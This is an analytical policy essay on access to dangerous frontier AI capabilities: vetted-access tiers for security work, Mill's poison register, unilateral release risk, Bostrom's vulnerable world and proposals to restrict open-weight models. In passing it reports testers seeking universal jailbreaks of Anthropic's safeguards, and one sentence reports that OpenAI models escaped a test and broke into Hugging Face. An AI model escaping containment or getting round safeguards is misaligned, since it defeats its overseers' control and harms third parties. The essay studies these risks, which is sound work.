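Some critics object less to the limits than to a company setting them. Calling the limits paternalistic is not quite right, because they mainly protect people other than the user. The stronger complaint is that the company answers to nobody. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* contends that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy models that matter for national security. It also criticises the White House for intervening without specific legal authority or clear thresholds. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball himself describes the frontier laboratory as a new "center of political and economic power".

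Switching to another company helps a novelist whose crime scene sets off one company's filter, but it helps a virologist less if every frontier laboratory blocks the same field. Audits would help more if they also covered the reasons for each limit and gave users a way to appeal. Otherwise a company could too easily describe a limit on competitors as a safety measure.

Outside testers working for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a general way past Anthropic's safeguards, though the British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it probably could not rule out such methods, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely. Within days American officials had learned of a way round some of the safeguards, although Ball noted that nobody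 had made clear how serious it was.

A hosted service can at least repair such a weakness for everyone, and the government made such repairs part of the settlement. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, according to a letter described in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. A repair can't undo an attack or take back instructions the model has already given. How much that matters depends on the marginal risk.

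### Limits on "the same terms"

Even without security limits, a laboratory can't serve everyone who wants its best model. Anton Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI is zero-sum because every user takes up scarce computing power, unlike ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge for use until it had enough capacity. Fable 5's price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written was more than three times what Moonshot charged for Kimi K3. Even when everyone is charged the same price, a bank can afford to use the model far more than a village school can.

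The hardest problem for a service that ignores who its users are is that legitimate and malicious users can make identical requests. A hospital's security engineer and an extortionist may both ask a model to find flaws in the same patient-records system, and the service must either help both or refuse both. Anthropic made exceptions almost from the start. It gave approved defenders Mythos 5, and planned to let a small number of life scientists use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. These exceptions allow useful work that the safeguards would block, but they give some people more access than the public has, and someone has to choose who gets it.

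## The case for giving vetted users more than the public

In chapter V of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered how a free country should regulate the sale of poison. He accepted that a government may take precautions against a crime before anyone commits it. He also thought this power easier to abuse than the power to punish, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier, which gives officials a reason to remove it. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could rightly ban it. But many people want it for innocent purposes, and Mill objected to a ban because it would infringe their liberty, not because it would infringe the seller's.

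### Mill's register of poisons

Mill accepted two lighter measures. The first was a warning label, since any buyer would want to know that the product is poisonous. The second was a register in which the seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the buyer's stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might also have to bring a witness. Mill compared this to the signatures and witnesses that the law requires for contracts, which give a court evidence if the parties later disagree. These steps take an honest buyer a few minutes, leave evidence against a murderer, and don't require anyone to decide whether the buyer deserves the poison. Mill rejected requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate, because it would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses.

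A developer that records requests, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, already has a far more detailed register than the one Mill proposed for poison sales, because a chemist knows what was sold but not what the buyer did with it.

A register of AI users would also be a weaker deterrent than Mill's register of poison buyers, which works because murderers fear that police will trace the poison and arrest them. Attack code doesn't show which model wrote it, and the attacker may live in a country that won't arrest them. A pathogen could kill many people before anyone consulted a register. Supporters of vetting therefore want a check before access, which is closer to the doctor's certificate Mill opposed than to his register. To answer him, they have to show that a register alone is too weak and that honest people can pass the check cheaply.

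Mill accepted stricter rules for some people than for others. He thought someone convicted of drunken violence could be punished for getting drunk again, and that only people known or vouched for as respectable should sell drink for consumption on the spot. But he opposed limiting the number of drinking houses to make drink harder to get, partly because a limit would inconvenience everyone when only some would abuse easy access. By the same reasoning, a developer may turn away an applicant with a bad record, but should not reject good applicants merely to limit the number of users.

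### A head start for defenders

Mill wanted precautions that left honest buyers almost as free as before. Supporters of vetting also want to put defenders ahead of attackers. Mowshowitz calls it "the bad scenario" if both sides have the same model, though it would be worse if attackers had the better one. He says defenders need "an actively superior model, first", because otherwise attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. He adds that defenders used to have many more talented people, since most people don't want to be criminals. AI reduces the need for talent, so a criminal group can now grow as fast as its money allows.

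Suppose a new AI model lets a defender find a flaw and install a repair everywhere in 60 days, and lets an attacker find and exploit the same flaw in five. If both get the model on the same day, the system is exposed for 55 days. If the defender gets it 90 days earlier, the repair is in place before the attacker starts. The head start doesn't help with flaws that the defender misses or is too busy to repair. It also ends once attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, and in June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months.

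Differential access is a strategy for creating such a head start. Its supporters complain that developers usually consider only how criminals might use a model, not which defenders could use it safely. The strategy has three versions, with stricter ones for more dangerous models.

- **Promote access** is for models that add little risk, for example because open models can already do the same things. The developer may publish the weights, offer early access, or pay important defenders to adopt the model.
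- **Manage access** is for medium and some higher risks. The developer checks who its customers are and controls which abilities each of them can use. This costs more to run and slows adoption, so the developer should start with defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers.
- **Deny by default** is for the highest risks, such as a model that would give its users the hacking power of a state. Only a few defenders get in, after strict checks and under constant monitoring. Others may get a weaker tool, or the model's operator may test their systems for them. In the extreme case only the developer and governments have access.

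A developer also assesses how well each defender could keep the model secure and how much an attack on that defender would harm society. A hospital with outdated computers would struggle to secure the model, and an attack on the hospital would do great harm. Under the strategy, the developer offers such a hospital extra help or a safer form of access, which a simple pass-or-fail test would not provide.

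### Project Glasswing and its successor

Anthropic began with a policy close to "deny by default". *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that eleven outside partners would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Members agreed to share what they learned as far as they could.

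On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those given access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says it looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, roughly a thousand times as many as it had given access.

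Nolan reported that Mythos 5 replaced the preview a week later at $10 and $50, the same price as the public Fable 5. The current version, Mythos 5.2, costs $8 and $40. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model and score differently only on tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. Vetted users therefore get the same model with fewer blocks. This weakens the head start that Mowshowitz wants, because an attacker who got around Fable's safeguards would have the same model as the defenders.

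In October Anthropic moved towards "manage access" by opening Mythos to any security team that could qualify. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) justified the change by saying that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". Glasswing members move into the highest of the program's three tiers. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

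| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised break-in tests on systems such as power grids and flight software |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
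| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, now often longer | None |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at each higher tier. An individual applying for Defense Access must show government photo identification and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a company's own team of testers must also show that the company has a serious security programme, that someone in authority approves each test in advance, and that the team has relevant certificates or published work. The American government helps review every application for Specialized Access. In all three tiers, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, and normally keeps records of use. No tier loosens the safeguards on biology, and life scientists who need them loosened apply to a separate programme.

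The lowest tier is fairly close to Mill's register, since users mostly have to say who they are and what they want the model for. The middle tier's requirement for certificates and published work is closer to the rule Mill rejected.

### OpenAI's trusted access

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was shifting from limiting what its models do to checking who uses them. The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses vetted users less often.

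The scheme is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak and has two levels. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on some models for tasks such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and research into new flaws, and is normally open only to organisations. Blue approval alone makes no difference on the newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Access to the specialised GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, requires another approval in addition to Red.

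OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It doesn't publish how it weighs these factors, but it warns that buying its products doesn't guarantee access.

Vetted users can get far more help from AI than the public. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that an earlier specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of advanced security requests in an internal OpenAI test, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that gap probably comes from refusals rather than a difference in skill. Without vetted access, a professional tester may find the tool useless.

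### Tiers run by a public body

Both companies write their own rules and judge their own applicants. Toh and Jain (2026), of the SAFE AI Foundation, would give both jobs to public or independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, their proposal published in September, divides AI into three tiers according to what people need it for.

"AI for Learning" covers deliberately limited models, which anyone could download and use anonymously. "AI for Exploration" covers stronger models for research and business. Users would have to register, their use would be recorded, and checks would be stricter for more capable models. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" covers the most capable models. Only vetted organisations with a legitimate need could use these, nobody could download them, and every use would be traceable to someone accountable.

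Four things determine a model's tier: its abilities, how independently it can act, how much harm it could do in the field where people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The model goes into the highest tier that any one of them warrants. A developer therefore couldn't get a model with frontier hacking skills into the learning tier by calling it a teaching aid.

This rule is weak because it assigns whole models to tiers. Fable 5.2 is a frontier model, so it would belong in the highest tier, and a tax adviser who never asks about hacking would lose access to it. Vetting people only for the dangerous abilities, as Anthropic does, takes much less away from the public. But the proposal is right that the company selling a model shouldn't choose who can use it, and a public body could vet people for particular abilities just as well as for whole models.

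### Five applicants

Suppose five applicants want a model that can find and exploit software flaws.

- A large bank has forty security staff and a good record, and handles payments for ten million customers.
- A rural hospital has one part-time technician and 30,000 patients.
- A freelance tester has reported many flaws to software companies but runs no important systems.
- A student of twenty wins hacking contests but has never reported a real flaw.
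- A foreign power company has a skilled team and supplies five million homes, but an intruder got in with a stolen password two years ago.

The result depends almost entirely on the criterion.

| Criterion | Bank | Hospital | Tester | Student | Power company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What they protect | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Record | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
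| Nationality (citizens and domestic organisations only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| All four together | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Mill's register | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Requiring all four admits only the bank, which was already the best defended. Requiring only nationality admits the student and excludes a company that supplies electricity to millions of people. A government may have reason to fear that a foreign company will pass its access to a hostile state, but nationality is a poor measure of that risk, and a rule based on it also raises a question of fairness between nations.

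If the aim is to prevent the most harm, priority should depend on what an applicant protects, and skill should decide what kind of help it gets. The bank can run the model itself, and so can the power company once it has shown that a stolen password would no longer be enough to get in. Nobody at the hospital has time to use the model, so it would gain more from having someone else scan its systems and help with repairs. The tester should qualify on their track record, because what a tester protects depends on the client. The student could practise on simulated systems under supervision. Refusing every beginner would be shortsighted, since future defenders have to come from today's students.

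Under Anthropic's actual rules, the bank could get Defense Access and probably Red Team Access. The hospital could apply for Defense Access if it met basic security conditions, which become stricter on 15 December 2026. The power company could also apply, because the programme's published requirements include no nationality test. The student might qualify as an individual researcher, though Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) describes that route as being for researchers who have already reported vulnerabilities.

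Freelance testers have the most trouble, and one with an excellent record could wait longer than a mediocre firm. Defense Access covers hunting for flaws independently, for example to earn the rewards that companies offer. Work for clients needs a separate approval, and authorised break-in tests need Red Team Access, which individuals can't apply for. The tester would have to set up a firm, which would need either a recognised proof in its own name, such as a recent credit for discovering a publicly listed flaw, or at least two certified testers and a year of registration.

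### Companies as kingmakers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* warned in June 2026 that the laboratories had become a new centre of power. Security companies had long competed on staff, data and infrastructure, but now they also needed a laboratory's permission to use its best model. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

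The concern is greatest where a laboratory sells its own security products. Anthropic offers Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. A company that wants to build rival products on a vetted model needs Anthropic's approval for each one, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model instructions directly. The rule has a real safety purpose, because a vetted company could otherwise pass the model on to people nobody had checked, but it also lets Anthropic decide which competitors may use its best model.

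A defender of vetting can reply that the process has improved. Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members privately, but anyone can now read the conditions and apply, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven days. Anthropic still judges the applications, though, and it can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An applicant who suspects favouritism cannot appeal to anyone outside the company. Published criteria, written reasons for refusals and an outside appeal would address most of the concern about favouritism. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such large cybersecurity projects. Letting a government choose would not by itself make the choice fair, because officials can have favourites too, and in June they drew up their own list of permitted institutions.

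### Small defenders

Selecting members by how many people a disaster could affect favours large organisations. A hospital with 30,000 patients will never meet a threshold of 100 million people, but the company that writes its records software might, and it could pass its fixes on to the hospital.

Developers can also give small defenders the results of a model's work without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos runs in the background and the customer receives only a security alert or a suggested patch, so the customer can't ask it to write an exploit. This works well for the hospital but poorly for the tester, who often has to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

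Money is another barrier. Mill wrote that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" to people who can't afford the higher price. If checking a hospital's software meant reading 50 million tokens and writing five million, it would cost $1,875 at the April price and $600 at the price of Mythos 5.2. The developers also subsidise some of this work. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. It also launched free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in credits to defenders.

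Credits pay for computing, but the part-time technician still has to test each patch and install it without interrupting care. Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July, yet Anthropic said in October that the danger had not fallen enough. A longer list of flaws can burden an organisation that can't repair the ones it already knows about.

### Scarce computing power

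In April, a cynic could reasonably have suspected that the laboratories were restricting their best models because they couldn't serve everyone, and using safety as an excuse. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for every purpose, including harmless ones, and charged members a high price once their credits ran out. Axios remarked that selective access let the laboratories keep dangerous skills away from criminals while also making money from those skills.

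A company short of computing power would limit how much people use a model, whatever they ask, while a company worried about attacks would limit what they ask. Anthropic now applies both limits separately. Subscribers on its Max and Ultra plans can use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable and Mythos models combined. The public can use Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, for almost anything except the dangerous subjects. A shortage of computing power can't explain why users need vetting to work on an exploit but not to run a long programming job on the same model, though it may help explain why the first group was so small.

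### Leaks

Vetting fails if the wrong people get in. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. As far as is known, these accounts were not vetted, so the case doesn't prove that criminals can pass a stricter check, but it gives an idea of how much effort a determined organisation will make. Checking photo identification and business records makes false accounts harder to create, but it doesn't stop a real employee from misusing access or a thief from using that employee's computer.

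Monitoring is also harder once a user has passed vetting. Approved testers write exploits as part of their normal work, so a request for one is not the warning sign it would be from a member of the public. The developer instead has to judge whether the target's owner has agreed to the test, which the request may not reveal. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that researchers set, but a dishonest user can lie about those limits.

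The risk grows with the number of people admitted. Suppose one approved user in 100,000 turns to crime. A programme with 5,000 users, 25 at each of 200 organisations, would have about a 5% chance of including such a person. A programme with two million users, ten at each of 200,000 organisations, would include about twenty. A developer can cut off those twenty when it finds them, and it can give most users only the lower tier. But if it admits the hundreds of thousands of defenders who need help, it can't know them as well as it knew the first fifty organisations.

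## The case for state restriction, or for denying the technology to everyone

A vetting scheme can expel a member who turns to crime, which may be soon enough for theft or extortion but is too late if the member has used the model to start a pandemic. People who fear that kind of misuse want far fewer users than a vetting scheme would admit. Some want governments to hold the most dangerous models or decide who may have them, and others want nobody to build them.

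### The argument from numbers

Suppose N people use a model, and each independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that none of them causes one is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Chance per user (p) | 1,000 users | 1 million users | 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| One in 10 million | 0.01% | 10% | Almost certain |
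| One in 100 million | 0.001% | 1% | 63% |

This argument holds even if almost everyone is harmless. If one user in a million would use the model to cause a catastrophe, then a catastrophe is more likely than not once a million people have it, but very unlikely if only a thousand do.

The formula assumes that users are independent, but they aren't. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the model can help with a catastrophe, but if it can, each user's chance of causing one is ten in a million. The average chance per user is still one in a million. Yet the risk of at least one catastrophe among a million users falls from 63% to about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the model can't help any of them. If it can, the expected number of catastrophes is about ten. Testing a model before release is valuable partly because it helps show whether the model can help with a catastrophe. Users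 also influence each other, since a successful attack may inspire imitators.

The formula gives the total risk, but a decision about release should depend on the marginal risk. If the same million people already have another model that gives each of them a chance of 0.9 in a million, the existing risk is 59%, and the new model adds only about four percentage points. Wider access could also help defenders. If it let them stop half of all attempts, the risk from a million users would fall from 63% to 39%. The formula also leaves out benefits, so using it alone would give a reason not to teach chemistry.

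Finally, the people who keep access may be more dangerous than the average user. If a thousand officials control a model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it for something catastrophic, the chance that at least one of them does is again about 63%. A small group is safer only if its members are trustworthy or someone can restrain them.

### Ten developers and one release

Limiting the number of users requires control over every developer, because a single developer who publishes weights gives the model to everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that such releases can happen too often even if every developer means well.

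Suppose ten developers have similar models, and publishing any of them would do more harm than good. Each developer wants to serve the common good but has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication would help. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes. The developer that publishes is the most optimistic of the ten, and the most optimistic estimate in a group tends to be too high even if no member is biased. The winner of an auction often overpays for the same reason.

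One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but it took only one, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They might share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or accept a majority vote. If the ten developers voted, and their errors were independent, a majority would approve the harmful release about once in 7,000 times. Laboratories read the same research and compete for the same customers, so their errors probably overlap. Voting would then help less, though the risk that at least one laboratory wrongly releases the technology would also be smaller.

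An obvious objection is that conformity would have stopped some admirable people. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case themselves, and suggest that the vote might include outsiders and that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone more generally.

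Including outsiders makes sense for AI, because a release affects many people who don't run laboratories. In a democracy, that favours a public decision over an agreement among companies. But a public process can also block releases that should go ahead. If ten agencies could each veto a beneficial release, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, they would block it 65% of the time. It would be better to give the decision to one accountable body.

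### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what a society would have to do if mass destruction became easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball, but they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, some people would have done it out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what happened.

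Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

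A technology that is destructive enough can be a black ball even if it is hard to use. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen capable of killing billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. This is a reason to restrict help with biological weapons more tightly than help with hacking, even if the biological help is harder to use.

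Bostrom also estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. If the threshold is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude across a range of three to six, halving their number would rarely change the outcome. By this reasoning, slightly stricter vetting would achieve little against the worst dangers. It would have to reduce the number of dangerous people with access by a large factor.

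Bostrom considers extremely effective policing. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom adds that it might take years to build, so a society that waited for the danger to appear could be too late. A society might instead build the system in advance and leave most of it unused.

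Critics answer that such a system invites tyranny. Bostrom accepts that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control every part of life, and he does not say whether the protection would be worth it. The formula for users also applies to governments. If there were a 1% chance each year that a despot gained control of the system, the chance over a century would be 63%. Even if one government left the system unused, the next could switch it on. A permanent tyranny would itself be a catastrophe, so anyone who defends the Panopticon has to weigh this risk against the attacks it would prevent.

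Most supporters of restricting AI propose measures far narrower than the Panopticon, and Bostrom discusses some too. One is to let a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA as a service so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Hosted access similarly lets people use an AI model without having their own copy. As long as dangerous models need a data centre, a state can control them by monitoring a small number of large buildings, but once they run on ordinary laptops, it would have to monitor the laptops. People who value privacy therefore have a reason to support some restrictions before that happens. However, those restrictions may work only temporarily if computers keep getting cheaper and models more efficient.

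### Keeping dangerous models among states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adapts nuclear policy to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on AI risk. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, invests in AI and defence companies. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which sold data services to AI developers and the American military.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter each other, keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors" such as terrorists, and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armies. The second part, non-proliferation, treats advanced chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Governments would track the chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect model weights from theft, and safeguards would limit what the public could do with a model. Deterrence works through the threat of sabotage. If one state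 tried to dominate the others with AI, rivals would disable its project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think superpowers already face this threat.

The argument from numbers supports non-proliferation, since there are only about 200 states, compared with eight billion people. States also have territory and populations to lose, which makes them easier to deter than a suicidal individual. But governments have carried out many of history's largest massacres, and a plan that reserves the strongest AI for them does little to protect people whose own government is the threat. Fear of sabotage might stop a state from trying to dominate its rivals, but not from using AI to repress its citizens. A democracy that adopted this plan would need strong limits on its own officials as well as on terrorists.

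The plan also depends on who has the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China about 15%. This concentration makes the technology easier to control, but it gives most countries no say in the controls. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that open models are one of the few ways for poorer countries to gain AI capacity of their own. The nuclear system at least offers help with civilian nuclear power to states without nuclear weapons. An AI version would probably need a comparable offer, such as guaranteed access to safer models.

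### Nobody at all

Some people would prefer that nobody build such systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Others, such as Michael Dickens, want a pause. These campaigns are mainly about AI far beyond today's models, but one could also call for a ban or pause on munitions-grade AI.

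A total ban is the simplest way to treat everyone equally, since nobody gets access. No company chooses who gets the technology, and no government keeps it for itself. A ban also avoids having to judge who deserves trust, which is the weakest part of both vetting and non-proliferation.

Denying the technology to everyone would sacrifice major benefits because the dangerous abilities are dual-use. A model good enough at programming to repair a complicated system can probably also find ways to attack it, so banning the ability to attack would take away much of the ability to repair. Bostrom thinks that stopping technological development in general would itself be a catastrophe, though he accepts bans on especially dangerous lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. A ban on AI models designed to create pathogens would be similarly narrow, but a ban on every model capable of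 writing exploits would cover much of today's AI industry.

It is also too late for a complete ban, because models of this kind exist and people have downloaded some of them. A ban could still stop stronger models, and inspectors could look for the large data centres used to train them, as long as training requires such centres. But the ban would have to cover every country able to train these models, and a government that secretly cheated would gain the monopoly the ban was meant to prevent.

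### Guns and innocent owners

All these restrictions deny a tool to people who would never misuse it. Philosophers have debated whether that is fair in the case of guns.

Michael Huemer argued in 2003 that people have a right to own guns, mainly because they have a right to defend themselves. He says that owning a gun hurts nobody unless the owner decides to misuse it. He imagines a killer breaking into a house where two people, the "victim" and the "accomplice", are staying. The victim reaches for a gun, but the accomplice takes it away, and the killer succeeds. Huemer thinks the accomplice has done something nearly as bad as murder, even if he had never dealt with the killer before. He argues that a government does something similar when it disarms people who then die because they can't defend themselves. In his view, a ban would be justified only if its benefits were many times greater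 than its harms.

Hugh LaFollette, writing in 2000, gave more weight to how dangerous a thing is. He argued that the more harm a weapon can do, the stronger the case for controlling it. He separated the question of which guns private citizens may own from the question of how to restrict the guns they may own. For those guns, he suggested making owners liable for any harm done with them and requiring insurance to cover it.

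The case for restriction depends heavily on the size of the possible harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each extra user has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a cyberattack that costs $50 million. The average cost is $50 per user, which insurance could cover. Now suppose each user has the same chance of causing a pandemic that kills ten million people. That is an average of ten deaths per user, and no insurer could pay for the disaster. Even if the chance were one in a billion, there would be one expected death for every hundred users. A ban on help that could lead to such a pandemic could probably pass even Huemer's demanding test, but a ban on help with cyberattacks would be much harder to justify, especially if it applied to someone who needs the tool for defence.

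Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, describes how an open-weight model helped the victim of a cyberattack. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The model helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A ban on that model would have put the government in roughly the position of Huemer's accomplice. The case doesn't show that everyone should have such a model, since vetted access to a closed one might have been enough. But a government that takes away a defensive tool should make sure that defenders can quickly get another.

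### The July 2026 proposals

American officials were considering such a ban that same month. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), in 2025 they had discussed four measures against Chinese models. One would have put several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to special licence rules. Another was a security warning to discourage companies from using the models. A third would have let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. The fourth would have used powers over supply chains. Officials who thought regulation would hold back innovation blocked all four, but some of them had left the government by the time Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026.

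Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying American models through distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Other officials worried that American companies would come to depend on Chinese suppliers. Danger from K3 itself was a weaker reason to act. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that American and British government testers had just found K3 well below other frontier models at hacking. A ban on business use might reduce dependence on China or punish copying, but neither aim has much to do with keeping attack tools from criminals.

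David Sacks, a technology investor and outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

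Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. Open weights matter little to that danger, because the worst model might be trained in secret by a government for its army. His second fear is misuse by attackers, which he thinks open weights may make worse. He asked for tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

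Amodei is right that a ban on business use misses the people most likely to launch attacks. The tests he proposes are better aimed, but they would affect open models more than closed ones. A closed model with a dangerous ability might pass because its safeguards stay in place. An open model with the same ability should fail if users can easily remove its safeguards. The same test could stop the strongest open models without naming them, and developers of closed models would benefit. That is fair if the difference in danger is real, and Amodei wants to test whether it is. He also points to research that might make open models safer. But because laboratories have so much to gain from the result, someone else should write the tests and decide what counts as passing.

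No ban followed. In early August the White House settled on a voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models before release. It said the scheme placed no restrictions on open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that by November officials were considering a rule requiring companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. They still hadn't restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over the models.

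### What controls can do once weights are public

Export controls depend on people asking for permission, which nobody has to do once a model's weights are public. People can copy the file from a foreign website, pass it on privately, or build it into another product. In a joint report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. Officials could find that equipment, such as a radio on a tower, but an AI model can be altered, renamed and built into a product that doesn't mention it. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, a Chinese model.

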